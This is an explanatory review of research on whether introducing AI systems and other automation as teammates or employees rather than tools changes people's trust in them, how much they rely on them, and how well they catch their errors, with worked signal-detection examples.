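# How presenting a machine as a teammate affects trust and reliance

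## What are teammate framing, reliance and trust calibration?

Teammate framing means presenting a machine to its users as a partner, teammate, employee or wingman rather than as a tool. The term refers only to how the machine is introduced, whatever it can do. An airline could call a simple warning light a teammate, and a hospital could call a very capable AI system a piece of software. Air forces describe drones as "loyal wingmen", and some companies introduce AI systems as employees. Psychologists and engineers study the practice because people who work with automated systems repeatedly have to decide whether to go along with them, and the introduction might influence those decisions.

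Suppose two airports buy the same program, which examines X-ray images of luggage and recommends either searching a bag or letting it through. It makes the same mistakes at both airports. The first airport tells its screeners that they have a new detection tool, and the second tells its screeners that a new teammate is joining the shift. Do the screeners at the second airport treat the program differently, and if so, do they catch more weapons or fewer?

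A machine called a "teammate" usually differs from other machines in more than the label. The second airport might also give the program a first name and a pleasant voice. Researchers call such humanlike features anthropomorphic cues, and either the cues or the label can be used without the other. Teamwork behaviour is what the machine does to share the work, such as warning a screener that an image is too cluttered to read, or taking the easy bags when the queue grows. This behaviour makes the program more useful, whatever it is called. If an experimenter changes the label, the voice and the behaviour all at once and people then follow the machine more, nobody can tell which change caused the increase. It would also be sensible to follow a machine more because it now flags its own weak spots, but following it more because of its name may not be.

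Role presentation is the role that an organisation or experimenter says a machine has, and role perception is the role that the user believes it has. A screener at the second airport may hear the program called a "teammate" and still think of it as scanner software, while a screener at the first may come to regard the "tool" as a colleague after a few months. If the label makes no difference in an experiment, participants may have believed it and acted as before, or they may never have believed it. To find out which, the experimenter has to ask them what they took the machine to be.

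### Trust, reliance and being right

*Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, gives the field's usual definition of trust: the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Someone who isn't vulnerable, such as a screener who would lose nothing by missing a weapon, has little occasion to trust anything. Lee and See treat trust as part of a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

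Reliance is a behaviour, such as a screener letting the program's output stand. Compliance is doing what the machine signals or recommends. The two largely coincide when an aid always gives a recommendation, but research on alarms distinguishes them. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, follows Joachim Meyer in using compliance for acting when an alarm sounds and reliance for not acting when it is silent. A screener complies by opening every flagged bag and relies by letting every unflagged bag through. The distinction matters because frequent false alarms reduce compliance, while missed targets reduce reliance. Patton calls the two together "dependence", which is close to what most writers on AI advice mean by reliance.

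These words don't imply that the person did well. Overreliance is accepting the machine's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Earlier writers called overreliance misuse and underreliance disuse. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

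Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. A person overtrusts a machine when their trust exceeds its capabilities and distrusts it when their trust falls short of them. Lee and See add two refinements. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a machine that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A screener with highly specific trust might trust the program's judgments about knives but doubt its judgments about bags full of electronics. These refinements matter because a person can trust a machine to the right degree on average and still trust it in the wrong cases.

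Specificity is harder to achieve when there are several machines. Under system-wide trust, people judge them all as one, and a fault in one lowers trust in the rest. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report to the US Air Force's research office, describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that classified vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of the time while the other three made no errors. Students without accuracy information gave all four drones similar trust ratings. Students who received accuracy figures and feedback gave ratings that better matched each drone's accuracy, but their performance hardly improved.

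A claim about teammate framing has to specify which outcome it concerns: what people say they feel, what they do, or whether what they do is right. Introducing a machine as a teammate could easily change one of these without changing the others.

### What a trust questionnaire misses

The easiest way to study trust is to ask people to rate it, but these ratings only weakly predict behaviour. Patton averaged the correlations from published studies between participants' trust ratings and how often they used the automation or agreed with it. The weighted mean was 0.15, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so trust ratings would account for about 2% of the variation in behaviour between people. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from a study with six participants. Ratings were somewhat better at predicting how often people looked at the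 automation to check on it. The average correlation there was −0.31, meaning that people who trusted the automation more tended to check it less, but this average is based on very few studies.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, came to the same view and also compared trust with dependence across levels of reliability. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence, so an evaluator with only the ratings would have overestimated the change in behaviour.

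Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, and their chain from belief to behaviour shows where other factors intervene. An operator may trust an automated system but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Someone with too much to do may accept whatever the machine recommends without trusting it. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, also point out that questionnaires treat trust as static, although it changes with experience.

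Teammate framing adds another difficulty, because it may raise a machine's ratings without changing anything else. A person who has just heard the machine described as a teammate may rate it more warmly because that is how people talk about teammates.

Trust does matter for reliance, though. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 cases with a simulated AI assistant. For each case, the doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, made a final choice, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust in the assistant. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

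The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Patton's correlations compare one person with another, and one person's 8 out of 10 may mean much the same as another person's 6. Srinivasan and Thomason collected a trust rating after every case and compared it with the next decision, so their data also capture how a person's trust changes while working with a machine. Both findings imply that a single questionnaire at the end of an experiment is poor evidence of what people did during it. Even a rating that predicted reliance perfectly would not show whether people were right to rely on the machine.

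### The two airports in numbers

Some invented numbers show how the outcomes can diverge. Each airport tests the program on 100 bags, and its recommendation is right for 80. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. Screeners who heard "tool" accept 72 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Screeners who heard "teammate" accept 76 right recommendations and 13 wrong ones. A third airport gives its screeners a better account of which kinds of bag the program tends to misread, and they accept 76 right recommendations and 6 wrong ones.

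| Invented results for 100 bags | Tool | Teammate | Better account of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 10 | 13 | 6 |
| All recommendations accepted | 82 | 89 | 82 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 83 | 90 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.28 | 1.26 | 2.17 |
| Bias (c; lower means readier to accept) | −0.64 | −1.02 | −0.56 |

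The teammate label led to one more correct decision at the second airport than at the first. Its screeners had four fewer cases of underreliance but accepted three more of the machine's errors. If accepting a wrong recommendation does, on average, over a third more harm than rejecting a right one, the second airport is worse off than the first, even though its screeners are correct more often.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse how people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is a right recommendation. The hit rate, H, is the share of right recommendations that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong ones that they accept. (A false alarm in this sense is a mistake by the person and has nothing to do with an alarm that sounds for no reason.) Two quantities follow:

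d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The quantity d′ measures how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and c measures whether they generally lean towards accepting recommendations (negative values) or rejecting them (positive values).

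At the first airport H is 0.90 and F is 0.50, which gives a d′ of 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. At the second they are 0.95 and 0.65, and d′ is 1.645 − 0.385 = 1.26. The second airport's screeners are no better at spotting the program's errors, but they are more willing to accept its recommendations, right or wrong, so c falls from −0.64 to −1.02. At the third airport H is 0.95 again but F is 0.30, and d′ rises to 1.645 + 0.524 = 2.17 because the screeners there know something that helps them pick out the bad recommendations.

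A greater readiness to accept recommendations can be an improvement in one workplace and a hazard in another. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same theory to people checking AI-assisted work, describes overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. It includes the standard formula for the best criterion, which depends on how often the material is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is. For a program that is right four times in five, with both mistakes equally harmful and a d′ of 1.28, the best value of c is about −1.08. The "tool" screeners were too suspicious by that standard, and the label moved the "teammate" screeners almost to the ideal point. If wrongly accepting a recommendation is four times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, the best c becomes 0. Both groups are then too lenient, and the label has made matters worse.

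Screeners at the first and third airports both accept 82 recommendations out of 100. A manager who logged only acceptance would conclude that explaining the program's limits had achieved nothing, when it had produced eight more correct decisions. The same manager would see a clear effect at the second airport, where there was only one more correct decision. Acceptance alone doesn't measure calibration, because it counts the recommendations people should have accepted together with those they should have rejected.

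Small samples can make d′ hard to calculate. A screener who rejects all 20 wrong recommendations has a false-alarm rate of 0, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, giving a rate of 0.5/21. With so few wrong recommendations, one person's d′ is still only a rough estimate.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

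The airport figures don't show what the screeners would have decided by themselves. If the program clears a bag that contains a knife and the screener lets it through, the program may have misled the screener, or the screener may have already missed the knife. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found the field divided over whether to distinguish these cases. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, as the airport example does. Another ten record the person's own answer first and look at what happens when the AI's answer differs.

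*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies reliance by whether people keep or change their first answer after seeing the AI's advice. If the person was right and the AI wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is overreliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, changing to the AI's answer is correct AI reliance and keeping the first answer is underreliance. If they agreed from the start, researchers can't infer reliance. Researchers turn these counts into two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of initial mistakes that people correct when the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people resist when their first answer was right. Reporting the rates separately prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in the other.

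Simpler measures remain common. Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right, so both have the same limitation as the manager's acceptance log. When the task calls for a numerical estimate, researchers can also measure how far people move towards the advice, which is known as the weight of advice. The vocabulary can be confusing, since one school of thought in the review uses "beneficial over-reliance" for a person who drops a wrong answer and adopts the AI's right one.

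Asking people to record a first answer before they see the machine's recommendation changes the task. A person who has just committed to an answer may defend it, and many people at work see the recommendation before they have formed a view. Raees and Papangelis also note that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, because it produces a contradiction. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the natural diagnosis is that the person relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers who go through such results case by case often find that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's errors, which looks like relying on it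 too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that the definition fails to separate the difficulty of judging how often the AI is right from the difficulty of recognising the particular cases in which it is wrong.

Their alternative starts from the reliance level, the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare this with the level of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. Reliance loss is the part of the person's shortfall that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They measure both by the payoff from the decisions, because a mistaken preference for the AI hardly matters when the person and the AI were equally likely to be right. In the airport example, the teammate label affects reliance loss, while the better account of limits mainly affects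 discrimination loss.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. By the formulas above, those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, which indicates weak discrimination, and a c of about +0.63, which indicates a strong leaning towards rejection. The invented screeners leaned the other way, partly because the airport figures include all the bags on which screener and program would have agreed anyway, while Berger and colleagues count only disagreements.

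The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, so people would have been correct in those 21 if they had always accepted its advice. Their actual choices were correct in about 17 or 18. On tasks like these, a label that only made people readier to accept advice could have raised their accuracy, provided that both kinds of mistake were equally serious. Improving discrimination looks harder. In four of the datasets, some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's judgement, but Berger and colleagues found no consistent rise in d′ among them.

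## Does calling a machine a teammate raise people's trust in it?

Calling a machine a teammate sometimes raises people's trust in it, though the word itself may have little effect. In a naval game with 60 players and an online task with 778 participants, people gave a machine higher trust ratings if the experimenters had introduced it as a teammate. People who only read about an AI system at work saw it as a tool however the text described it. In another experiment, a video presenting language models as tools led to more trust than one presenting them as companions. Even so, companies increasingly brand their AI agents as "AI teammates" or "AI employees", according to *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

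### A team name and a shared evaluation

Social psychologists can make strangers feel like a team by giving them a common name or by making each person's result depend on how the whole group does. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tried both methods on people working with a computer, varying each independently to separate their effects.

The 56 participants, all undergraduates, ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a compass, by importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views on the items with a computer and ranked them again. The researchers told some students that they belonged to the "blue team" and that their teammate was the "blue computer". They told the rest that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". In each group, some students expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer, while others expected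 to be evaluated only on their own work. The computer gave everyone the same comments. Its ranking always reordered the student's own in the same way (the item that the student had put second always came fifth), so every student faced the same amount of disagreement.

Expecting a shared evaluation had large effects. Students who did felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better, and said they were more open to its influence, which was measured on a scale that included trust in the information. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The team name had no detectable effect on any of these.

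The published test statistics allow a rough estimate of the size of the differences, assuming equal groups. The shared evaluation raised openness to influence by about 1.0 standard deviation and conformity by about 0.9. (A difference of 1.0 puts the average member of one group above about 84% of the other.) Students with and without the team name differed by only about 0.04 and 0.13 on the same measures. Nass and colleagues seem too confident when they argue that a larger sample would not have changed this result. With 28 students on each side, chance can easily shift such an estimate by half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a modest effect of the name. They can, however, rule out an effect nearly as large as that of the shared evaluation.

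Another explanation they offer is that a team name works only when it makes people feel that they depend on each other. Their experiment couldn't test this, because the researchers told every student explicitly whether the evaluation was shared. The students therefore already knew whether they depended on the computer, and the name had nothing to add. Most workplaces don't say whether evaluation is shared, so an employee who hears an AI system called a "teammate" may infer that the two of them will succeed or fail together.

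Students who shared an evaluation with the computer may have had a practical reason to agree with it, whether or not they felt any team spirit. The students who conformed more were not showing better judgement, because the computer had based its ranking on theirs and not on any knowledge of deserts. The experiment therefore measured what students felt and did, but it cannot show whether they were right to conform.

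### Permission to bypass the partner

James Walliser used a more elaborate task in his doctoral research, reported in *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents* (2017) and also described in Shaw's Air Force report. Participants played Strike Group Defender, a game designed to train US Navy personnel to defend ships. Each player worked with a partner to protect a group of ships from incoming missiles. Players could complete the task without much teamwork, but they could earn a higher score if they and their partner coordinated, communicated and backed each other up.

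The study had 60 participants in four groups of 15. In two groups, a confederate of the experimenter sat at a second computer and acted as a human partner. In the other two, participants saw a second computer switched on with nobody at it and believed their partner was an autonomous system. One group of each kind was told that the partner was a teammate and that they should aim for the best possible team performance. The other was told to treat the partner as a tool, which they could direct or bypass during the game.

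The teammate instruction raised six of the ten attitude ratings: trust, confidence, cohesion, perceived similarity, interdependence and a sense of shared goals. It had no significant effect on the other four, which were collaborative climate, information quality, role clarity and team perception. None of the ten ratings differed detectably between human and machine partners, and neither did the instruction's effect on them.

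Shaw reports which differences were significant but not how large they were. With 30 people in each group, a difference has to be at least about half a standard deviation to be significant at the usual 5% level, so trust rose by at least that much among these participants. The true effect may well be smaller, because experiments that can detect only large differences tend to overestimate the ones they detect.

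The instruction made no significant difference to players' scores, whoever their partner was, though an experiment of this size would often miss an improvement smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. Walliser found that players who considered the partner a teammate both felt and behaved differently, but the behaviour in question was teamwork, such as communicating and adapting, rather than accepting or rejecting the partner's advice. Shaw suggests that a team structure may be necessary but not sufficient for better performance, and in Walliser's second experiment scores did rise when players and partners first went through a formal team-building exercise.

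In the first experiment, the two groups' instructions differed in more than the word "teammate", so we can't attribute the increase in trust, of half a standard deviation or more, to the word alone. The instructions told the "tool" players they could ignore their partner and gave the "teammate" players a team goal. Some of the ratings come close to repeating those instructions. Players who have just heard that they can ignore their partner will naturally report less interdependence, and those who have just heard about team performance will naturally report more shared goals.

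The trust rating doesn't repeat the instructions in this way, but they could still have affected it. A player who can bypass the partner is less vulnerable to its mistakes, and may report less trust simply because the game requires less of it. The result for team perception also casts doubt on the label as the cause, since this is one of the ratings that a team label should raise most easily. Shaw suggests that players may have had too little opportunity to share information, discuss roles and collaborate.

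### Working live with a language model

Neither experiment involved a machine that could hold a conversation. In *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025), 778 people did an online task that required them and a commercially available large language model to work together in real time. The experimenters presented the model as either a tool or a teammate.

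People who were introduced to the model as a teammate trusted it significantly more and wrote it warmer messages. They generally rated trust, acceptance and performance highly. Their earlier experience with AI still predicted how they perceived it, so the introduction did not erase their existing views.

This is better evidence than the naval game in several ways. The sample was about thirteen times as large, people can buy the system, and the participants dealt with it directly. But with a sample this large, even a small increase in trust can be statistically significant. If the experimenters divided the participants evenly, a difference of only 0.14 standard deviations would have been enough. With a difference that small, the average person in the teammate group would trust the system more than about 56% of the tool group did, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect could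 be much larger, but an organisation would need to know its size before expecting a change of name to transform its employees' attitudes.

The label affected more than questionnaire answers, since people also wrote warmer messages while they were working. But these messages don't measure reliance, because people can thank an AI teammate for a suggestion they ignore, or accept a tool's suggestions without thanking it. People may also have written more warmly because that is how people write to a teammate, a problem that also affects the trust ratings. Flathmann and colleagues conclude that presenting a capable AI as a teammate can improve perception and interaction, and their results support that. This doesn't establish whether people accepted more of the model's wrong answers or more of its right ones.

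### People who went on seeing a tool

A label can affect people only through what they take it to mean, and they often read very little into it. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, asked people to imagine a day at work in recruitment or science with the help of an AI system. Some read a description of the AI as a tool, and others read one of it as a teammate. The teammate description went well beyond the name, since it included communication and interdependence between the person and the AI. Of the 217 people left after exclusions, about 150 read about an AI and the rest read about a human assistant.

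The readers then rated the AI on a scale from 1 for a tool to 100 for a teammate. Those who had read about a tool gave it an average of 27.7, and those who had read about a teammate gave it 30.6. On a separate five-point scale of how much the AI was a teammate, the averages were 2.56 and 2.68. Neither difference was significant, and both groups on average saw the AI as closer to a tool than a teammate.

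The description did not make people see the AI as a teammate, so the experiment did not really test whether seeing an AI that way raises trust. Role presentation did not change role perception. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest several reasons. Their teammate had no emotional side, though some theorists regard emotion as part of being a teammate. Reading about a workday is also a poor substitute for living through it. And many readers may have already believed that an AI can't be a real teammate, which a short text was unlikely to change.

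When Hoffmann and colleagues ignored the descriptions and compared people by their own perceptions, those who saw the AI more as a teammate also trusted it more, with a strong correlation of 0.60. This doesn't show that turning a tool into a teammate would create trust. People who already trust AI may be more willing to call it a teammate, and a generally favourable attitude could raise both ratings. The analysis was also exploratory, because the team formed its hypotheses after seeing that the descriptions had little or no direct effect on the outcomes it had originally planned to study.

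Seeing the AI as a tool had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01), though the correlation should have been clearly negative if the two were opposites. People apparently have no trouble trusting something they see as a tool, as most of us do with a calculator. An organisation that wants its staff to trust a system may therefore not need to stop calling it a tool.

In *A Tool but not a Peer*, Fu, Lipman and colleagues found that people who interacted with a virtual agent in a group also kept seeing it as a tool. The agent had no humanlike appearance, and a hidden person produced some or all of its behaviour, a setup known as the Wizard of Oz method. People recognised the agent's personality from its social cues but judged its behaviour by its usefulness to the team, much as they would judge equipment. This shows that people can notice a machine's personality without accepting it as a peer.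 Because the paper presents two case studies and not a comparison of labels, it can't establish how common this reaction is.

How people talk about a machine does not reliably show what they think of it. In a simulated aircraft reconnaissance task, researchers recorded 44 people working in pairs alongside a synthetic pilot and counted how often they spoke of the pilot as a person or as an object. Personifying speech had no correlation with trust. Objectifying speech was associated with lower ratings of the pilot's trustworthiness, and neither kind of speech was related to team performance. Over time, the two people in a pair came to personify the pilot to a similar degree. The researchers think people personify it mainly because doing so makes communication easier.

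If that's right, a manager who hears employees call an AI system "she" should not conclude that they trust it. Hearing "that thing" may be better evidence that they distrust it, though the machine's performance, rather than the words, could have caused the distrust.

### When people trust a tool more

Team language might even lower trust. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they produce text, one presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit, and one presented them as social companions with intentions of their own. The videos shared the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and account of how language models learn from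 data.

Participants then rated their trust in the models' outputs on a seven-point scale. Those who had seen the tool video gave an average of 4.77, compared with 4.31 for the companion video, and the other two groups fell in between. The gap between the tool and companion groups is about 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the published confidence intervals. The companion video did influence its viewers, who thought language models more humanlike than the other participants did.

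There are two reasons not to treat this result as a refutation of the live experiments. First, people hope for sympathy from a companion but competent work from a teammate, so a video about companionship may draw attention away from the qualities that make an output trustworthy. Second, the tool video told people what language models are good for, which is a reason to trust them whatever they are called. People who watched no video gave ratings between those of the other two groups, so the gap may come as much from the tool video raising trust as from the companion video lowering it.

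Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time. Agreement varied little between groups, at 76.6% after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video, 75.1% after the machine video and 75.8% without a video. If the videos still produced the gap in trust seen in the first study, that gap did not lead to a similar difference in reliance.

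The machine video did make people more cautious about responses that contradicted themselves. Chen and colleagues had put contradictions in half of Theta's responses, such as stating that divers can visit a sunken city and then that diving there is banned. All groups agreed less with these responses, but people who had seen the machine video agreed least, with 57% of them, compared with 62% across all participants. This caution did not in itself make anyone more accurate, because inconsistent responses were just as likely as consistent ones to give the right answer. It might be more useful in ordinary use, where a contradiction is often a sign of error.

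The word "teammate" can also cause discomfort. Before its experiment with the language model, the same Clemson University group ran two studies of how the presentation of an AI teammate affects people's acceptance of it (Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, 2024, *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates*). Psychologists have since cited the group's work as evidence that calling an AI a teammate may provoke unease or other negative reactions. An employee who wonders whether a new system will take over part of her job could well prefer to hear it called a tool.

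### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation can account for all the results.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Setting | Attitudes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues, name | "Blue team" or separate colours | Live exchange | No detectable change | No detectable change in conformity |
| Nass and colleagues, evaluation | Shared with the computer or separate | Live exchange | More team feeling and openness to influence | More conformity |
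| Walliser, first experiment | Teammate with a team goal, or tool that players could bypass | Live game | Trust and five other ratings rose | More teamwork, no detectable change in score |
| Flathmann and colleagues | Teammate or tool | Live work with a language model | More trust | Warmer messages |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Description as teammate or tool | Imagined workday | AI still seen as a tool | Not applicable |
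| Chen and colleagues | Companion, tool or machine video, or no video | Survey, then prewritten answers | Most trust after the tool video | No overall change in agreement |

The increases in trust come from studies with live tasks. In a written scenario nothing depends on the AI, so people have no particular reason to trust or distrust it and can only report what they already think about such systems. But a live task is not enough to raise trust, as the blue team shows. Written scenarios can also change how people see an AI. In *What's in a Name?* (2026), students who read a vignette attributed more of a mind to an AI "teammate" than to an AI "tool".

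A bigger contrast between the groups doesn't guarantee a bigger effect. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote a whole description of a teammate, and Chen and colleagues made videos lasting almost five minutes, yet neither produced the expected rise in trust. The students in the desert task responded to just one additional fact, that they would share the computer's evaluation. The difference may be that this fact concerned their own situation rather than the machine, as did the permission to bypass the partner in Walliser's game. People seem to respond more strongly when an instruction changes what is at stake for them or what they are allowed to do than when it describes the machine differently.

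The language-model experiment is the hardest to fit into this account, because presenting the model as a teammate seems to have raised trust without any change in the stakes. The effect may be real but too small to detect without hundreds of participants. The task was also interdependent in both groups, so the word "teammate" may have reminded people of a dependence that already existed, which is the condition under which Nass and colleagues thought a team name could work.

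Prior experience also limits how much a label can do, and it may make people either more or less likely to see a machine as a teammate. In *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as a human-like teammate than an instrumental tool?*, participants watched simulated conversations between a user and an AI on a smartphone. They were more likely to rate the AI as a humanlike teammate after seeing more of the conversations. They were also more likely to do so if they had a less negative attitude towards robots or a greater general tendency to trust.

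In the second study by Chen and colleagues, familiarity instead lowered people's ratings of language models. Among viewers of the companion video, those who had already used Theta's answers rated the models' cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and remembering, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.8 among those who had not yet used them. The lower rating is unsurprising, since half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves. An introduction matters most before people have worked with a machine, because afterwards they can judge it by its performance. Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, so they provide little evidence about trust in an AI "teammate" that people have worked with for six months.

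A cleaner test would vary the word and the working arrangement separately, as Nass and colleagues did. Some participants would hear the machine called a "teammate" and others a "tool", and only some in each group would be allowed to bypass it. The experimenters would ask everyone what they took the machine to be, and would have to record which of its right and wrong recommendations each person accepted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two labels, the experiment would need about 390 people per label, roughly the size of the language-model experiment and thirteen times that of the naval game.

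## Do people check an AI's work less when it is called an employee?

In a 2026 experiment with 813 managers, those told that an "AI employee" had drafted a set of documents caught about as many errors as those told that an AI tool had. The label seemed to matter only for managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisational charts. These managers missed more errors in the AI employee's drafts, but they also asked more often for someone else to check them.

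Wiles and colleagues, a team from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, ran the experiment. They had planted the errors, so they knew which ones each manager let through and could measure whether the managers were right to accept the work.

### AI agents on the organisational chart

Executives who present AI as an employee often hope to make it feel less foreign to staff, or to show investors and customers that the company is serious about AI, according to Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, a group that includes all of the original team. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. These are percentages of respondents, not companies, and about a fifth of the respondents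 worked at firms with more than 10,000 employees.

An executive at a logistics company told the researchers that the company has an AI agent with a job description and performance targets, and treats it as a peer of the people on its team. In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, a manager describes another organisation that calls its agent Kevin, where people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

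Many firms seem to present AI as both a teammate and a tool. Among managers whose firms list AI agents on the organisation chart, 51% said that their firm presents AI as a teammate and 76% said that it presents AI as a tool, so at least a quarter said both.

### The same drafts from a tool, ALEX-3 or Alex

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could. The documents were job descriptions for the human resources managers and budget documents for the finance managers. Everyone in a field received the same documents with the same errors, and the experiment varied only what they were told about who had drafted them.

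The researchers told 261 managers that they had used an AI tool to produce the drafts. Another 274 read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisational chart. The remaining 278 read the same about a human employee called Alex. Including Alex let the researchers check whether managers review any subordinate's work differently from a tool's output.

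When the researchers later asked who had drafted the documents, most managers answered correctly (76% of the tool group and about 89% of the ALEX-3 group). But the question tested memory, and a manager could remember that ALEX-3 was described as an "AI employee" while still thinking of it as software.

### Precision, recall and F1

A reviewer can fail by missing errors or by flagging passages that are fine. Suppose that the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, of which 8 really are errors. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8/12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of errors that the manager catches, here 8/20, or 0.40. The F1 score combines the two:

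F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This manager's F1 score is 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 / 1.07, or 0.50. The score is close to the lower of the two figures, so a manager can't score well by flagging almost nothing or almost everything. A manager who flags a single passage and is right has perfect precision but a recall of 0.05, which gives an F1 of about 0.10.

Each part of the score corresponds to one kind of mistaken reliance. Failing to flag an error is overreliance, and flagging a correct passage is underreliance. Recall matters most for judging whether people check an AI employee's work less, because it falls when managers miss errors.

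### No effect on average, and a drop in some firms

Across all the managers, the label made no detectable difference to the quality of the review. The average F1 was 0.48 in the tool group and 0.003 lower in the ALEX-3 group. Given the published standard error, the true average effect probably lies between a fall of 0.04 and a rise of 0.03. This is fairly good evidence against a large general effect, at least for a single session with an AI that the managers had only read about. The label also did not significantly change how often managers asked for further review when asking had a possible downside, or how much responsibility they assigned to themselves.

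Managers whose firms chart AI agents responded differently.

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with ALEX-3 | Firms that chart AI: AI tool | Firms that chart AI: change with ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Recall | 0.41 | −0.003 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.03 | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| Asked for further review at a possible cost | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
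| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Managers in these firms caught about 37 of every 100 errors when they believed a tool had written the drafts, and about 30 when they believed ALEX-3 had. If the estimate is right, that drop matters, but it is small compared with the 63 errors they missed under the tool label. With 20 minutes to check five documents, managers missed most of the errors under either label.

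These figures come from a preliminary draft of March 2026. Wiles and colleagues have since revised the paper, but the main results have hardly changed. Error detection in these firms also fell by about 16% in a July version, as HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports, and by 17% in a later one. In the March draft, the 16% is the fall in F1, which also reflects mistaken flags, while recall, the share of errors caught, fell by about 19%.

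The March draft dates the fieldwork to January 2025. This is probably a mistake, because the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), scheduled the experiment for 9 to 16 January 2026.

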